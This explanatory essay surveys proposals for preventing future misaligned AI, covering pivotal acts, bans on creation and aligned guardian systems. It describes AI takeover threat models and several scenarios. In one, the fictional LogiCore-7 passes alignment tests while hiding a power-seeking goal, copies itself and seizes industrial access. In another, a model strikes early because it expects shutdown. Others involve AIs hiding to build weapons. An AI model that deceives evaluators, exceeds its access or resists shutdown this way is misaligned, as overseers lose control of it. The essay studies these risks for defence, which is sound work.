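# Preventing every future misaligned AI: aligned guardian systems and bans on creation

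## Why aligning one AI does not stop a later misaligned one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Most of this work concerns how the people responsible for a single system can train it, test it, and respond when it goes wrong. But once many groups can build such systems, aligning one group's AI does not align the AI that another group will build next year or next century. If a single misaligned system could do irreparable harm, aligning all the others is not enough unless something also stops that one.

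Writers on the subject have proposed two broad remedies. Aligned AI systems could prevent or defeat later misaligned ones, or regulation and incentives could keep everyone from building a sufficiently capable system. Both look hard, in large part because either remedy has to keep working for as long as people can build AI.

### Optimizers and alignment

An optimizer is an AI system that plans and acts to bring about particular outcomes in the world. For example, an agent that is told to raise a company's sales, and then chooses and carries out the steps itself, is an optimizer, but software that labels photographs is not. A capable optimizer is one that could, if misaligned, permanently disempower humanity. Because this definition depends on what a system could bring about, nobody can tell from a blueprint alone which systems meet it, which makes the threshold hard to write into law.

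A system is misaligned if it pursues outcomes that its makers or humanity would reject. An intent-aligned system reliably tries to do what its human principals, the people it serves, want. A value-aligned system acts on good values of its own, even without instructions. The two kinds of alignment can conflict, since a principal may want something terrible.

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Christiano compares it to a human assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because he was trying to do what the employer wanted. Christiano also lists a more serious mistake: an aligned AI may build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. Even a perfectly loyal AI could therefore create the next dangerous system. In an interview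 on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described misalignment as the opposite of intent alignment, giving the example of a system that wants many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

### Why a capable misaligned optimizer would be dangerous

The concern is that a misaligned AI would seek power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument in six premises about the years up to 2070. First, it will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and that plan using a model of the world good enough to show what gaining power would achieve. Second, people will have strong incentives to build them. Third, building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do but still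 look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with bad objectives would have a reason to work against the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith put the probability of all six premises together at about 5% in 2021, and at over 10% in May 2022.

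Michael Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute who takes the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI) seriously, argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people reject this picture because they are used to technology that humans ultimately control. Some doubts are better argued. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while humans will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. He also thought it possible that suites of narrower programs would do most of the useful work, with no single planner in charge, and he noted that claims that a task requires some humanlike capability have often been wrong. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay answering a book-length case for doom, describes a hopeful sequence in which developers first make AI agents as trustworthy as the best people alive and then direct those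 agents to solve the rest of the problem.

These are reasons to think that any given system may well turn out safe, but they are weaker reasons to think that every system will. If each new capable optimizer has a 99% chance of turning out well, and failures are independent, the chance that a hundred of them all turn out well is only about 37%.

### The second system problem

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight tells a story about two builders. The first, who is smart and careful, solves the extremely difficult problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone or build, directly or through other AIs, one that could. Her neighbour sees how good it is and builds his own, but he is sloppy, and his AI kills everyone. Dynomight concludes that if AI is dangerous by default, knowing how to build a safe one is not enough, because someone must also make sure that nobody anywhere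 ever builds an unsafe one.

The story is simplified, but its reasoning holds. The careful builder's success shows others what is possible and attracts imitators. She can publish her method, but they may not want to use it if that means giving up capability, speed or money, a sacrifice researchers call the alignment tax. Carlsmith's third premise is that a safe system is much harder to build than one that merely looks attractive. If so, less careful builders are more likely to produce the dangerous kind. The problem would shrink a great deal if safe methods were also the cheapest and most effective, because careless builders would then adopt them out of self-interest and only deliberate misuse would remain.

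Dynomight considers whether society could make itself harder to destroy, using nuclear weapons as an example. The most powerful warhead in the American stockpile, exploded in the air, has a heavy-damage radius of about 3 km. If people were spread evenly at the average density of the continental United States, 42.9 per square kilometre, that circle would hold 1,213 of them. Manhattan is around 670 times denser. Dispersing the cities would keep any one bomb from ending civilization, but people would have to give up civilization as they know it. The same strategy looks even weaker against AI, which could try to get around the precaution. If people were divided into sealed cells of five million to contain an engineered virus, an AI much smarter than them could make a virus that birds carry, or attack the ozone layer instead.

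That leaves stopping the second system, either before anyone builds it or before it does damage. A guardian AI, meaning an aligned AI or group of them charged with preventing or defeating misaligned ones, might do both. It could serve as a standing defence or carry out a pivotal act, a single action by one AI project that ends the danger from all its rivals. Bans on creation would constrain the builders through regulation of AI development, secrecy in research, restricted access to hardware, or surveillance. Dynomight suspects that such measures have little to do with the technical problem of alignment and may be harder than solving it. A guardian could also help enforce a ban.

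### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The worry about AI is one instance of a more general worry about invention. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom credits luck, since technology policy has not been especially careful or wise, and he observes that people can draw balls but cannot put them back.

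Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep his discovery secret, but he could have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics outright, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. Confiscating the ingredients would have worked little better, because no civilization can do without metal, and broken glass lies around for decades. In the version Bostrom calls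 optimistic, people abandon the cities, informers watch their neighbours, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the world as it stands, and it has three features:

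- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all when vital national security interests are at stake.
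- Diverse motivations. Very many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom adds that the more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to produce and still threaten civilization. A bomb that wrecks one city is a threat to civilization only if hundreds of people can make it, whereas a pathogen that kills billions from one release is a threat even if only one team succeeds in making it. If five semi-skilled people could make such a pathogen in a year, he expects that civilization would probably last only a few years. A capable optimizer is similar to the pathogen in that a single one is enough to threaten civilization, even if it is very difficult to build.

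Bostrom describes a scenario that, unlike the pathogen example, requires no malice. In his variant of the Manhattan Project, careful calculation leaves a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and settling the question would take another ten years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany might not. AI developers who distrust their own systems but distrust their competitors more are in much the same position, so keeping AI away from fanatics would solve only part of the problem.

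Bostrom leaves open how likely the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is to be true, but holds that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, under which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He treats the two as ends of a continuum, and imagines a planet to show how little its inhabitants might know about which end they live at. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers fire, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Nobody there has seen anything burn. But once its chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, anyone can start a fire hot enough to break the carbon dioxide down into more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the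 sands.

Thought experiments of this sort show that a world can be vulnerable without visible signs, but they don't tell us how likely it is that ours is. Humanity's long history without a black ball is weak evidence that our world is not vulnerable. It is weak because that history covers lower levels of technology than those in question, and because, as Nielsen notes, researchers who understand a subject can find dangerous arrangements of matter that billions of years of chance never produced.

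Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world can still avoid catastrophe. A period of vulnerability can end if protective technology makes the harm practical to stop, or if the dangerous capability is lost. He lists four possible ways to stabilize the world in the meantime: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He expects little from the first two as general solutions, since halting all invention would itself be a catastrophe. A ban on capable optimizers would restrict only one line of technology, but it would still need policing and international agreement to hold. A guardian AI would automate protection or policing. Either approach would move the world away from its default condition and create obvious dangers for liberty, which anyone proposing it has to address.

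### Obedience to a reckless user

A later system can be dangerous even if it stays under human control. Nielsen argues that superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever wields it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system for an airborne virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola, and for help making and releasing it. A system intent-aligned to that user would comply. By the definitions given earlier, it would also be misaligned, because humanity would reject the outcome.

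People like this user have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and its leaders turned from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. The cult produced the nerve agent sarin and carried out several attacks with chemical and biological weapons. The attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but the cult's stocks of sarin could have killed far more. Nielsen fears that AI would greatly increase the supply of what he calls "apocalyptic competence".

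Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen argues that others can undo the training. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. The finding concerns the model's willingness to help, and producing a working pathogen would take more than that. It applies to models that anyone can download and alter. For models that a company keeps private, theft is the more immediate danger. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends limiting the number of actors who can deploy AI in high-risk ways on their own, for example by securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) against theft by reckless actors.

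Nielsen also argues more broadly that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal with an objective target, while the restrictions that make a system safe are complicated and contested, and armies, open-source groups and consumer companies will each define them differently. The argument seems strongest for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, like the recipe for a virus. It is weaker for systems that act on their own, since customers have little use for an agent that ignores their requests. Nielsen accepts that the market supplies some safety of this kind, but he thinks this safety also makes AI more attractive to buy and so brings dangerous capabilities sooner.

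Herd (2024) raises a similar worry in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, predicting that the leaders of AI projects will probably make their systems follow orders, because that looks easier than instilling good values and because people who run such projects like power. If systems able to improve themselves then spread, each new owner is one more person who might order a surprise attack before somebody else does. Herd thinks a handful of governments could live with this risk for a time, but not indefinitely. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes further, arguing that solving intent alignment first could leave the world in more danger than before, and proposes aligning AI with values that societies choose democratically. That would address misuse of that particular system, but not the risk from a careless builder elsewhere who never agreed to use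 those values.

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that humanity has always dealt with dangerous inventions as they came. Governments can control DNA synthesis equipment, laboratories can screen requests, police can watch for cults, and AI will help with all of it. He agrees that this will work well in the short term, but worries that institutions may not adapt in time if capabilities arrive suddenly. He cites Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can fail to foresee a sudden jump in capabilities, though it does not show that AI will make one.

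### What "every future system" demands

Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that someone builds a capable misaligned optimizer and nothing stops it. If *h* stays constant, humanity's chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. With *h* at 0.1%, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. For any constant *h* above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero over time.

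When the risk changes from year to year, the chance of survival is the product of (1 − *h*) over all the years, where *h* is each year's risk. If the yearly risks are small, this product is close to *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is their sum. The table compares five cases, with *t* as the number of years elapsed. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the actual danger.

| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives indefinitely |
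|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, falls as 1/(100 + *t*) | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 50 years | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every 10 years | 86% | 86% | 86% |

In the last row, the yearly risks add up to about 0.15 however long the series runs, so the chance of survival levels off at about *e*^(−0.15), or 0.86. Lasting security therefore requires the yearly risk to fall fast enough that the total stays small, even if the risk never reaches zero. Steady improvement can be too slow. In the row with 1/(100 + *t*), the risk drops every year and reaches 0.1% after nine centuries, yet the total grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero.

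Carlsmith's figure of over 10% by 2070, revised in 2022, averages at least 0.2% a year over those 48 years. The risk would not really be spread evenly, since his premises require the dangerous systems to exist first. Still, if a risk of that size stayed constant, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in nine.

The risk of a fatal misaligned AI depends as much on how many groups build AI as on how careful each group is. If a thousand groups each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of producing such a system, the chance that at least one does is about 1% per year. If the number of groups doubles every decade as AI becomes cheaper to build, the risk per group must fall to a quarter of its previous level each decade just to halve the total risk.

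The estimated chance of survival is somewhat higher if we are unsure which kind of world we live in. Someone who gives even odds to a friendly world with no risk and a world with a constant 0.1% risk a year should put the chance of surviving a thousand years at about 68%. Over longer periods, nearly all the remaining chance of survival comes from the possibility that the world was friendly from the start.

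How soon the risk starts to fall also matters, even over a long horizon. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, half of the total risk comes in the first ten years. If it stayed at 1% for an extra decade before starting to fall, the chance of surviving indefinitely would drop from 86% to about 78%.

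## Using the first aligned AI to stop all rival projects at once

Whoever first builds a powerful aligned AI could use it to stop every other project before any of them produces a capable misaligned optimizer. This would be a pivotal act, an idea that comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A successful act would bring the yearly risk close to zero in one step, so humanity would not have to depend on every later builder being careful.

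### What makes an act pivotal

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that while only a few projects have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, one of them must use it for a task large enough to prevent the others from building an unaligned one. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most advanced AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the large companies hold back, weaker groups will catch up later unless hardware and software progress both halt worldwide. Building something harmless instead would not help, he writes, because a system as safe as a sponge would not stop anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

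His usual example of such a task is burning all the GPUs in the world. He does not propose doing this. He believes every act that would work is politically unthinkable, so he chose one he could disown, and he calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required. Burning every GPU would take molecular-scale machines, called nanomachines, that could hunt down the chips in a very complicated environment, and he thinks aligning an AI to direct them would be needlessly hard. He uses the example mainly to test other people's ideas, by asking whether a proposed alignment method would work on a system strong enough to shut down every GPU. He thinks many clever proposals fail because the system they describe could not shut down the GPUs, or because a system that could would no longer be easy to align.

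*Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines the term more broadly as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. Dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game would be much the same.

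Curing cancer is not pivotal by this standard, because rival projects would carry on. Copying fifty human researchers into software and running them at 10,000 times normal speed might be pivotal, because they would have far more time to work on alignment, although they could still fail to solve it. Arbital treats a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case. But most of the debate about pivotal acts has been about a narrower kind, in which one project ends the danger from its rivals.

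### Why a limited task looked easier to align

Advocates hoped that a pivotal act would let builders avoid the hardest part of alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts an AI that carries out orders of limited scope with a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own judgement. A Sovereign would need a nearly complete account of human values, while the limited AI would only need to identify safe ways to do a particular job and could ask its users about ambiguous orders. Builders could also restrict the limited AI's powers, because a finite job takes limited effort, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Even so, Arbital calls the easier problem "insanely difficult" rather than "impossibly difficult".

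A commenter beneath that entry doubted that the limited system was much safer. The commenter argued that it would soon be too slow to be useful if it consulted people about every longer-term decision. The commenter also argued that if it could follow instructions without doing harm, it must already predict its users well, so it could predict the instructions too. The system's defender replied that an AI can learn to avoid unnecessary changes, and to report any large ones for approval, without learning everything that people care about. The defender thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign would be a lot harder to build.

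A cautious system of this kind would suit a small job well, such as making a burrito, the defender's example. It is less clear that caution about side effects helps with shutting down every AI project on Earth, because the intended effect is itself enormous and people would have to approve consequences they could hardly foresee.

MIRI (2017) described how a limited system could lead to a good long-run future, reasoning backwards from that outcome. People need a stable period without time pressure to work out what future they want. To get one, somebody must first end the acute risk period, the years in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. This requires a suitable technology, which MIRI thought would most likely come from an aligned AI doing a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. The AI should be "minimal", with only the capabilities it needs for those tasks, because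 each further capability would make alignment harder. MIRI presented this sequence as the most plausible explanation of how things might go well.

### From a technical lead to a lasting halt

The project's lead must be long enough for it to align its system and then stop all rival projects before anyone else deploys a dangerous system. If its lead is two years and alignment takes eighteen months, it has six months to stop every other project in the world. If a spy steals the code, the lead may shrink to almost nothing. MIRI also wanted such a project to have strong secrecy, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, and developers who understand what each part of their system is doing. In 2017, it did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions.

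The act then has to work everywhere, including in states with nuclear weapons and at undeclared sites. It also has to work quickly, since a project with warning could hide its computers or rush its own system into use. The nearest government might also arrest the team and seize the AI as soon as it noticed what was happening, and the backing of a small state would not deter a large one. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that this political problem would remain even after someone solved alignment. He does not know how to solve it, though he considers it much easier than alignment.

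Next, the project has to prevent rebuilding, which a one-time act can't do. Destroying every chip factory would leave the designs and many of the engineers. Within a generation people would have new factories, or better algorithms that could produce AGI on surviving chips. Suppose the risk is a constant 1% a year, and destroying the factories removes it for only ten years. The chance of surviving a century rises only from 37% to 40%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is still zero.

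A delay is worth more if people use it to make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, even while the chip factories are gone. Skipping the first ten years then raises the chance of surviving indefinitely from 86% to about 93%. But this assumes safety research would continue at the same pace in a world that had just lost its chip industry.

The act would count as pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense only if it kept working. He has said that nanomachines would qualify if they melted the existing GPU farms and stopped anyone from assembling a new system with more than one networked GPU. Chip designers might respond with hardware that the nanomachines didn't recognize, or developers might switch to CPUs. Defenders of the idea answer that a project with such abilities could act again when necessary. The project would then have to police AI development permanently, and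 its success would depend as much on this continued enforcement as on the first act.

Finally, once the project has disabled its rivals, it has to stop there and not use the same power to decide how everyone will live. But it can't switch the system off while others are still able to rebuild. It must keep enforcing the halt, hand that job to someone else, or wait until safe methods are so good and cheap that even careless builders use them.

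### The dilemma of the weak pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks that no AI too weak to hurt anybody could stop every other group from building AGI. Stopping them all takes a great deal of power, because some of them don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to do it. People can't do it unaided, or they would not need to wait for AI, so they need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves. Such a system would not be weak enough to be safe. As an example of an act that would achieve too little, he imagines someone letting GPT-4 loose on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments to improve public debate. That would be "cool", he writes, but a careless company would still destroy the world six months later.

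The builders would also have little chance to practise. Developers can train an AI on a task by letting it fail many times when failure does little harm, but they could not do this for a task like burning all the GPUs. Any good behaviour the system learned in safe conditions would have to carry over to a dangerous task it had never done. Yudkowsky compares running such a system to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it safe. He would accept a system that performed the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he does not think researchers are on course to achieve even that.

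The dilemma is convincing for acts of force, but it treats ability as a single scale, so that any AI able to do what people cannot is also able to overpower them. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is far better than any person at its task and is not a threat to humanity. Nobody has found a similarly narrow ability that would stop rival projects. Yudkowsky says people have looked for one, which is some evidence that none exists, but not proof. A narrow system might make it much easier for inspectors to detect secret AI training. But it would help only where governments had already agreed to inspections, so it would be one part of a ban and could not replace the agreement.

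MIRI has since turned towards bans. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research into building such AIs safely from 2000 to about 2022, and has more recently been raising the alarm about the race to build them. Its recent work includes a draft international agreement. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI reports that it has told policymakers and the public that the world needs a global halt since changing its strategy in 2024. The change fits Yudkowsky's dilemma. If only a dangerously strong AI can perform the act, and nobody knows how to align one in time, a project that tries may well cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

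### Critch's pivotal process

Andrew Critch, another researcher concerned about AI risk, agrees that there is no weak pivotal act, and sees this as a reason for no single group to attempt a strong one. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that planning such an act harms the institution that plans it, even if nobody carries it out. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes how. If a laboratory intends to burn all the world's GPUs, others will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to build AGI first and perform their own pivotal act. The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether one of them would slip out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the company for some greater good.

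Critch wants the world to change course, but he objects to getting the whole change from one person, institution or AI system. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built parts of it. He thinks a process would be safer, because change could come piece by piece and nobody would have reason to panic about one group's intentions. He accepts that it requires solving many coordination problems, and does not predict success.

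Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and operate the pulse emitters. He asked what violence Critch envisioned against countries that refused to submit, and how anyone could be sure the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. Other commenters raised technical problems. Software that could recognize a rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for that AI to hack. One reader thought that a pulse device without a nuclear explosion would still need a conventional warhead, so responding to a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia might amount to firing a missile at that country, which would make false alarms extremely dangerous.

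These objections show that an act can still be harsh when many institutions share in it. They do not answer Critch's point about races, since a system that many governments had agreed to build would give each of them less reason to fear a surprise attack by the others. Another reply is that Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of acting together. Governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even though people understand plagues far better than misaligned AI and much less money is at stake. One critic thought a lone project was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Critch answered that the act could not come from nowhere, and that others would begin to fear the project long before it was ready. Nobody has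 good figures for either side of this comparison.

Some readers suggested as a compromise that no laboratory should organize itself around a pivotal act, but that a laboratory that unexpectedly became able to perform one should consider doing so. This would avoid filling a company with people recruited to carry out such an act. But if everyone knew about the norm, laboratories would still have an incentive to race, because each would expect whichever one was in front to shut down the rest.

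### Soares on leaving the future open

Another objection is that a small group should not have so much control over everyone's future. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, agrees that such a group should not decide how the future goes. He would prefer a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't see one, so he thinks the job of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever is in a position to do it. In his view, they should end the danger without imposing their own values on the future, then hand the larger choices to some process that lets morality go on developing. He argues that locking in the values of any present-day society would be a tragedy, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs.

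Soares is fairly confident that people could find a good process once the danger had passed. Scientists have a good record on hard problems when they have time, and alignment researchers have already thought about how to hand over such decisions. He also expects the people who succeed to be unusually competent and sane, because alignment is so difficult. He says the serious researchers he knows of are all trying not to impose their own views on the future.

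The last two reasons are the weakest. The researchers who solve alignment may not control the system. A chief executive or a head of government could give the orders, and skill at alignment tells us little about what either would do with the result. Arbital notes a related drawback of limited systems. The makers of a Sovereign face temptation mainly while they are developing it, but the users of an AI that follows orders face it for as long as they have the system. Their good intentions would have to last as long as the enforcement did. Even if the group kept every promise, its legitimacy would still be in question.

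### If nobody acts while they can

Yudkowsky's scenario requires a large jump in ability, so that one project can do things its rivals cannot resist. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers what happens if progress is more gradual. Herd expects the first AGI would then be unable to make nanomachines that melt GPUs. It would have to use more conventional methods, hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try. A government would be more likely than a company to attempt it, but the risk of war would also be greater.

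If nobody acts, more and more people come to control AIs that can improve themselves. Herd compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. This one has many players, who play only once because the first to attack probably wins. An owner could tell an AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, and improve itself until it had an effective weapon. Defenders would have to find every such project in time.

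A commenter found a contradiction in claiming both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. To win, the first attacker must defeat all its rivals and keep new ones from appearing, which is exactly what a pivotal act requires. If that is too hard, the victory won't last, because somebody will build another AI and displace the winner.

Herd conceded that the two need the same capabilities, but argued that an act can be possible and still be difficult, bloody and dangerous. Decent people might delay until it could succeed only through something like a nuclear conflict, and a worse person might act first. Someone with selfish plans for the future would find it easier to tell an AI to hide and build an army of robots, which is not the first thing a good person would do with one.

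The commenter's point rules out the simplest version of Herd's argument, because pivotal acts cannot be impossible for everyone while first attacks reliably win. Another version still holds, because whether an attack is feasible depends partly on how much harm the attacker will accept. An attacker willing to kill most of humanity has few people left to police afterwards. A project that wants to spare everyone must keep watching people who can still build AI, so it needs more capability or more time to achieve an equally lasting result.

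The danger from ruthless owners grows with the number of owners, as the danger from careless builders does with the number of builders, although ruthless owners might hold back if they expected to lose. Herd cites Eli Tyre's analysis that a pre-emptive act is necessary when powerful AI favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and when people can develop and deploy the decisive weapons cheaply or quietly. If defenders can reliably detect and defeat attacks, both Herd's scenario and the case for acting first become much weaker.

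After discussing the essay with its readers, Herd changed his mind and predicted that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before such systems spread, even at considerable risk. He hopes they do it together. While only a few groups have AGI, they could declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, promise to share the benefits so that other governments join, and use their own systems to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

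## Whether aligned AIs could defend the world against later misaligned ones

If nobody carries out a pivotal act and no ban takes hold, people will keep building AI systems, some of which may be misaligned. A guardian AI could still protect humanity by defeating each dangerous system as it appears. This would leave other builders much freer than a pivotal act would, but the guardian would have to keep defeating dangerous systems for as long as people kept building them.

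An aligned guardian's chances depend largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier with the same resources. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* notes that most people, with notable exceptions, do not expect aligned superintelligences to protect the world indefinitely, and considers it more likely that offence will win. A reader objected that even one aligned AGI would make the world much safer, because it could help detect and prevent other systems that seek power. The author replied that preventing people from creating AI would probably mean acting against their will, which only a state could do legally. If a guardian did not stop people from building AI, it would have to defeat any misaligned systems after they were built.

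### From detection to repair

To defeat a hostile system, defenders have to notice that something is wrong, identify the system responsible, contain it before it does irreparable harm, and repair the damage. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, go through most of these steps with a fictional logistics AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its alignment tests before release, although it aims to maximize its own control over the network it runs on. Once deployed, it does its job very well, but it also plants copies of itself in other systems, which it explains as protection against faults, and gains access to industrial controls at partner warehouses. Routine checks find nothing because all this looks like legitimate work.

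Two other layers of defence catch it. Security software run by a separate body detects unusual encrypted traffic between LogiCore-7's servers and the warehouses. An independent monitor detects that the system is using far more computing power to copy itself than a logistics program should. A crisis centre combines the warnings and identifies LogiCore-7 as the likely source. Staff then isolate its main servers and the warehouse systems, repair the security flaws, tighten security at important sites, and eventually shut the AI down.

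The story shows how later layers can make up for the failure of an earlier one, but it makes the defenders' job fairly easy. LogiCore-7 moves slowly enough for several organizations to agree on a plan, its owners do not resist, and it sets off two separate alarms. Even so, the plan may be incomplete, because isolating the main servers does not remove the copies planted elsewhere, and one surviving copy could start again.

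Detection would also produce many false alarms, because hostile systems would presumably be rare. Suppose defenders monitor a million AI systems, of which 100 are hostile, and their detector catches 99% of the hostile ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, and only 99 of them will be real. Investigators could sort through these if they had time, but a guardian that automatically disconnected every suspect would shut down about a hundred harmless systems for each hostile one, and people probably would not tolerate that for long.

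Even if defenders identify the AI responsible, they may not know what to do about it. An owner who has lost control of an AI will probably welcome help, but Barten and Martin point out that some owners may not consider their AI a threat, and others may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. Defenders would then be fighting the owner as well as the AI. If the owner is a foreign government, a mistaken accusation could start a war.

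Hostile activity can also begin quietly. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* describes an incident in which AI agents contacted Artifactory, a program that stores software components, once on 8 May, again on 12 May and several more times on 13 May. Sustained, high-volume activity followed in early July, about eight weeks after the first contact. The dates don't establish how long detection took, but they show how little there may be to notice at first. If a hostile system doubled its computing power every week, it would have 256 times as much after eight weeks and be much harder to contain.

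Repairing damage helps only if people are still in charge afterwards. Society can recover from a blackout or a theft, but Barten and Martin note that, by definition, nobody can stop a takeover once it is complete. Defenders therefore have to stop any takeover before it is complete, even if they can withstand many smaller losses.

Defenders might learn from weaker attacks. Besides the patient kind of takeover, Barten and Martin describe a "blitz", in which an AI without much strategic foresight attacks during or soon after its development, perhaps because it expects its developers to shut it down or because it overestimates its chances. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Failed attempts would show defenders where they were vulnerable and might persuade governments to pay for better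 protection, but a more patient system would give no such warning.

### Why attackers may have the advantage

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful good AGIs would fail to defend against bad ones in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good systems, and defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

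Offence is often easier than defence because defenders have to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. For example, an attacker only has to make and release one dangerous pathogen, but defenders have to detect it, develop a treatment and deliver it to billions of people while the pathogen keeps spreading. An AI also has no body to infect, so it could poison the air without harming itself. Humanity would need an enormous number of sealed shelters to survive this.

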